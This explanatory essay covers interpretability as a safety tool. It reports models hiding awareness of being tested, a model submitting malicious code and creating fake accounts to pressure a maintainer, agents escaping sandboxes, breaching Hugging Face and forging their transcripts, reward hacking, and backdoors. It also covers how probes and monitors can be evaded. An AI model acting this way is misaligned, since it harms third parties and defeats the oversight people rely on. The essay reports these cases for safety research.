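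Testers could also write more realistic scenarios, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider it very difficult to make them realistic enough, at least in the long term. Steering therefore gave Anthropic an estimate that would have been hard to get from outputs alone.

The meaning of the estimate is less certain. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment is consistent with both explanations. Steering can also have side effects, because a direction that separates fictional scenarios from real ones may carry other information. Steering with random directions as a control rules out an effect from disturbing the model in general, but not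 a side effect of this particular direction.

### Suspicion that was missing from the transcript

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested, without writing this down. In Anthropic's pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these cases with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. They supported the findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Someone reading only the transcripts would have seen nothing wrong, although rewording the test to look more realistic might have revealed a change in behaviour.

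The researchers also used a benchmark in which AI agents try to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. Unlike a real audit, this test has a known answer, but a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

### Why a model attacked a real software project

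In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real target instead. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI found that these actions had caused no real-world harm.

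AISI's own researchers studied the model from the outside. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

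At least two explanations are possible. The model may represent its targets as simulated while it works and give a different answer only when asked, or its statements about simulation may have no influence on what it does. Both would produce the same transcript, so evidence from the activations could help decide between them.

Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the company's assessment for reasons like these. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision. A description of the activations would not be enough on its own, because these descriptions often include false details. Researchers would also need to change the supposed belief and see whether the attack stopped.

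XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

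An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help explain why the attacks stopped. If researchers steered the newer models to reduce their test awareness and the attacks returned, AISI's concern would look justified. If test awareness fell and the models still did not attack, better training would be the more likely explanation. The experiment requires access to the models' activations.

### The breach that nobody studied from the inside

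Also in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sealed-off environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Henry reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

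In this case, reading what the agents wrote might have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI says its current monitor, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. OpenAI is judging its own system, but this is still a point in favour of methods that don't examine a model's internals.

The same investigation showed a weakness in these methods. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries. The forgeries were all small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

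A monitor that reads activations does not depend on the agents' written account. It might still have failed here, since Nanda, Engels and colleagues say most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

### Neurons as detectors

Most tools for reading a model's activations have to be trained, but its neurons already exist. In their second study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether these neurons could help with safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the words it added according to the J-lens.

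The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An organisation that has examples of the harm it wants to detect should probably train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples yet, as with a new kind of misuse. The neurons also steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

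Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had given some of the models hidden problems, such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find it from the weights.

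Looking inside a model can help find backdoors, because a tester who sees only outputs has to guess the trigger, and there are quadrillions of possible three-token triggers. An auditor who has a copy of the model from before it was retrained can compare the two sets of weights without knowing the trigger. But this comparison would not reveal a problem that had been there since the start.

Another experiment concerned "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They usually test the model with questions, in this case from a cybersecurity test called WMDP-cyber, and take a fall in accuracy as a sign that the training worked. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning that generalised to new questions seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, with certain inputs switching the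 model into different behaviour.

This result matters most for open models, because someone with the weights might be able to undo the change. Testers could also discover the problem without looking inside the model, by finding a prompt that brings the answers back. But if they found no such prompt, they could not tell whether the knowledge was gone or they had asked in the wrong way.

### Monitoring models in use

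Monitors check many conversations, so they have to use little compute. A probe that reads an activation of 10,000 numbers needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and already computes the activations that the probe would read, so the probe would add about a ten-millionth to the computation. The model's size therefore doesn't prevent anyone from running a probe, though it may still be hard to find one that works.

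OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before AI reviewers, investigating agents and people. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The title's claim that models know they are cheating also goes further than a probe can show, because a signal that accompanies cheating may not be knowledge of it.

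Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production. Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still help if it makes different mistakes from other monitors. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts catches 90 out of 100 attacks, and a probe catches 50. If the probe's successes are unrelated to the transcript monitor's, it will catch about five of the ten attacks that the transcript monitor missed. If the probe also misses attacks with innocent-looking transcripts, it will catch none of the ten. Henry quotes Neel Nanda arguing that interpretability is useful in this way, as one layer of defence among several, "even if it'll miss many things".

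A model could also learn to evade a probe. Henry, who builds probes, cites a study by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attackers had access to the probe or control over training, which a deployed model may not have. But a developer who used a probe's output to train a model could accidentally create similar pressure to evade it. Henry has not yet shown that his own probes work against agents that know about them. He also wants to test whether a concept's direction stays the same when the prompt or task changes.

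AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

Potts's criticism is now partly out of date. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is roughly the kind of success story he wanted. An unplanned problem with this commercial model had made ordinary tests hard to trust, and researchers improved on those tests by working with the model's activations. But they measured a risk without reducing it. Monitors could reduce risks directly, but Anthropic does not yet trust its own enough to rely on them first. Examining a model's internals still has no obvious advantage for a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which anyone could see in the answers.

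### Predicting answers to altered problems

A model that solves a mathematics problem may have used a sound method or a shortcut that works only on that version of the problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest to see whether entrants can tell which from the model's internals. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems.

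The contest starts from 180 olympiad-level problems. For each one, the organisers write a small program that computes the right answer when details of the problem change. One problem, for example, gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides, and its program can handle many other lengths. The steps are:

1. Choose a problem that the model solves correctly.
2. Generate many altered versions of it.
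3. Label the original solution "not robust" if the model gets most of the altered versions wrong.
4. Ask contestants to predict the label from the original problem and the model's internals.

The organisers keep 30 of the problems secret for the final test, which gives about 240 cases across at least eight models. They have already found alterations that systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

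They also tried two simple methods on an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a small sample of problems.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the activations at the end of the problem | 58% (± 7.5) |
| Signals of the model's confidence while it reasons | 69% (± 10) |

The probe was barely better than guessing, even though the organisers used the layer where it worked best. The confidence signals did better, but they measure how sure the model is, not which method it is using. Both are starting points for contestants, so their scores do not show the best achievable performance. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that activation-based methods predicted the effects of edited prompts no better than a plain transcript did.

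A much simpler way to find out whether a model can solve the altered problems is to ask it to, which is how the organisers get the labels. Predictions from a model's internals would be more valuable where nobody can write the altered versions or check the answers, as with situations that have not arisen yet. A method would have to work well on checkable problems such as these before anyone could trust it in those cases.

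### Full understanding or useful results

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they were disappointed with progress towards that goal, including their own. Dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Models could compensate when researchers removed a part, which made experiments harder to interpret. Models that use tools over many steps are also harder to analyse than models that predict a single word.

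The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and finds a task that measures progress towards it on existing models. The goal might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the task might be to suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, changing the prompt, or using a probe. When a project begins from curiosity, they aim to explore for about two weeks before looking for a task that could show whether a discovery is real.

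Sonnet 4.5 is their main example. The best method used a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the pragmatic approach has its own risk, because a good score on a task may not mean progress towards the goal. In their example, a lie detector that flags only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically.

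Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's networks with few connections, defends the goal of full understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why someone might still want it. Researchers knew to look for test awareness because the model kept mentioning it. A steering vector for that concept would not have helped them find a problem they had never thought of, or shown that there were no others. In the networks with few connections, a detailed account of one circuit led researchers to predict a mistake with nested lists, which they then also found in ordinary models.

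Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that such networks show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable models. They would continue ambitious work as one bet among several, but judge it by what it helps people do. They expect an additional researcher to have more effect on practical problems. The disagreement is about how to spend limited time, and neither position assumes that large networks are impossible to understand.

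A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It will also continue basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

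Lindsey's reasons come largely from recent events:

- Models have taken harmful actions against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed ones, so developers need to investigate why.
- Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less easy to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
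- Developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

The strongest argument for examining models' internals is the decline of written reasoning. In the Sonnet 4.5 and Hugging Face cases, the models wrote down much of what investigators wanted to know. If future models write down less, transcript monitors will miss more, and internal methods could become more valuable even if they do not improve. Those methods would also become harder to check, because researchers often use the transcript to test their descriptions of the activations.

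In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider existing behavioural safeguards too weak against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures either. They treat interpretability as one method among many, to use alongside behavioural tests. The risks they list include methods that fail in deployment, attackers who exploit what researchers learn, and money that could have done more good elsewhere. Their first open problem is when safety requires an understanding of mechanisms at all.
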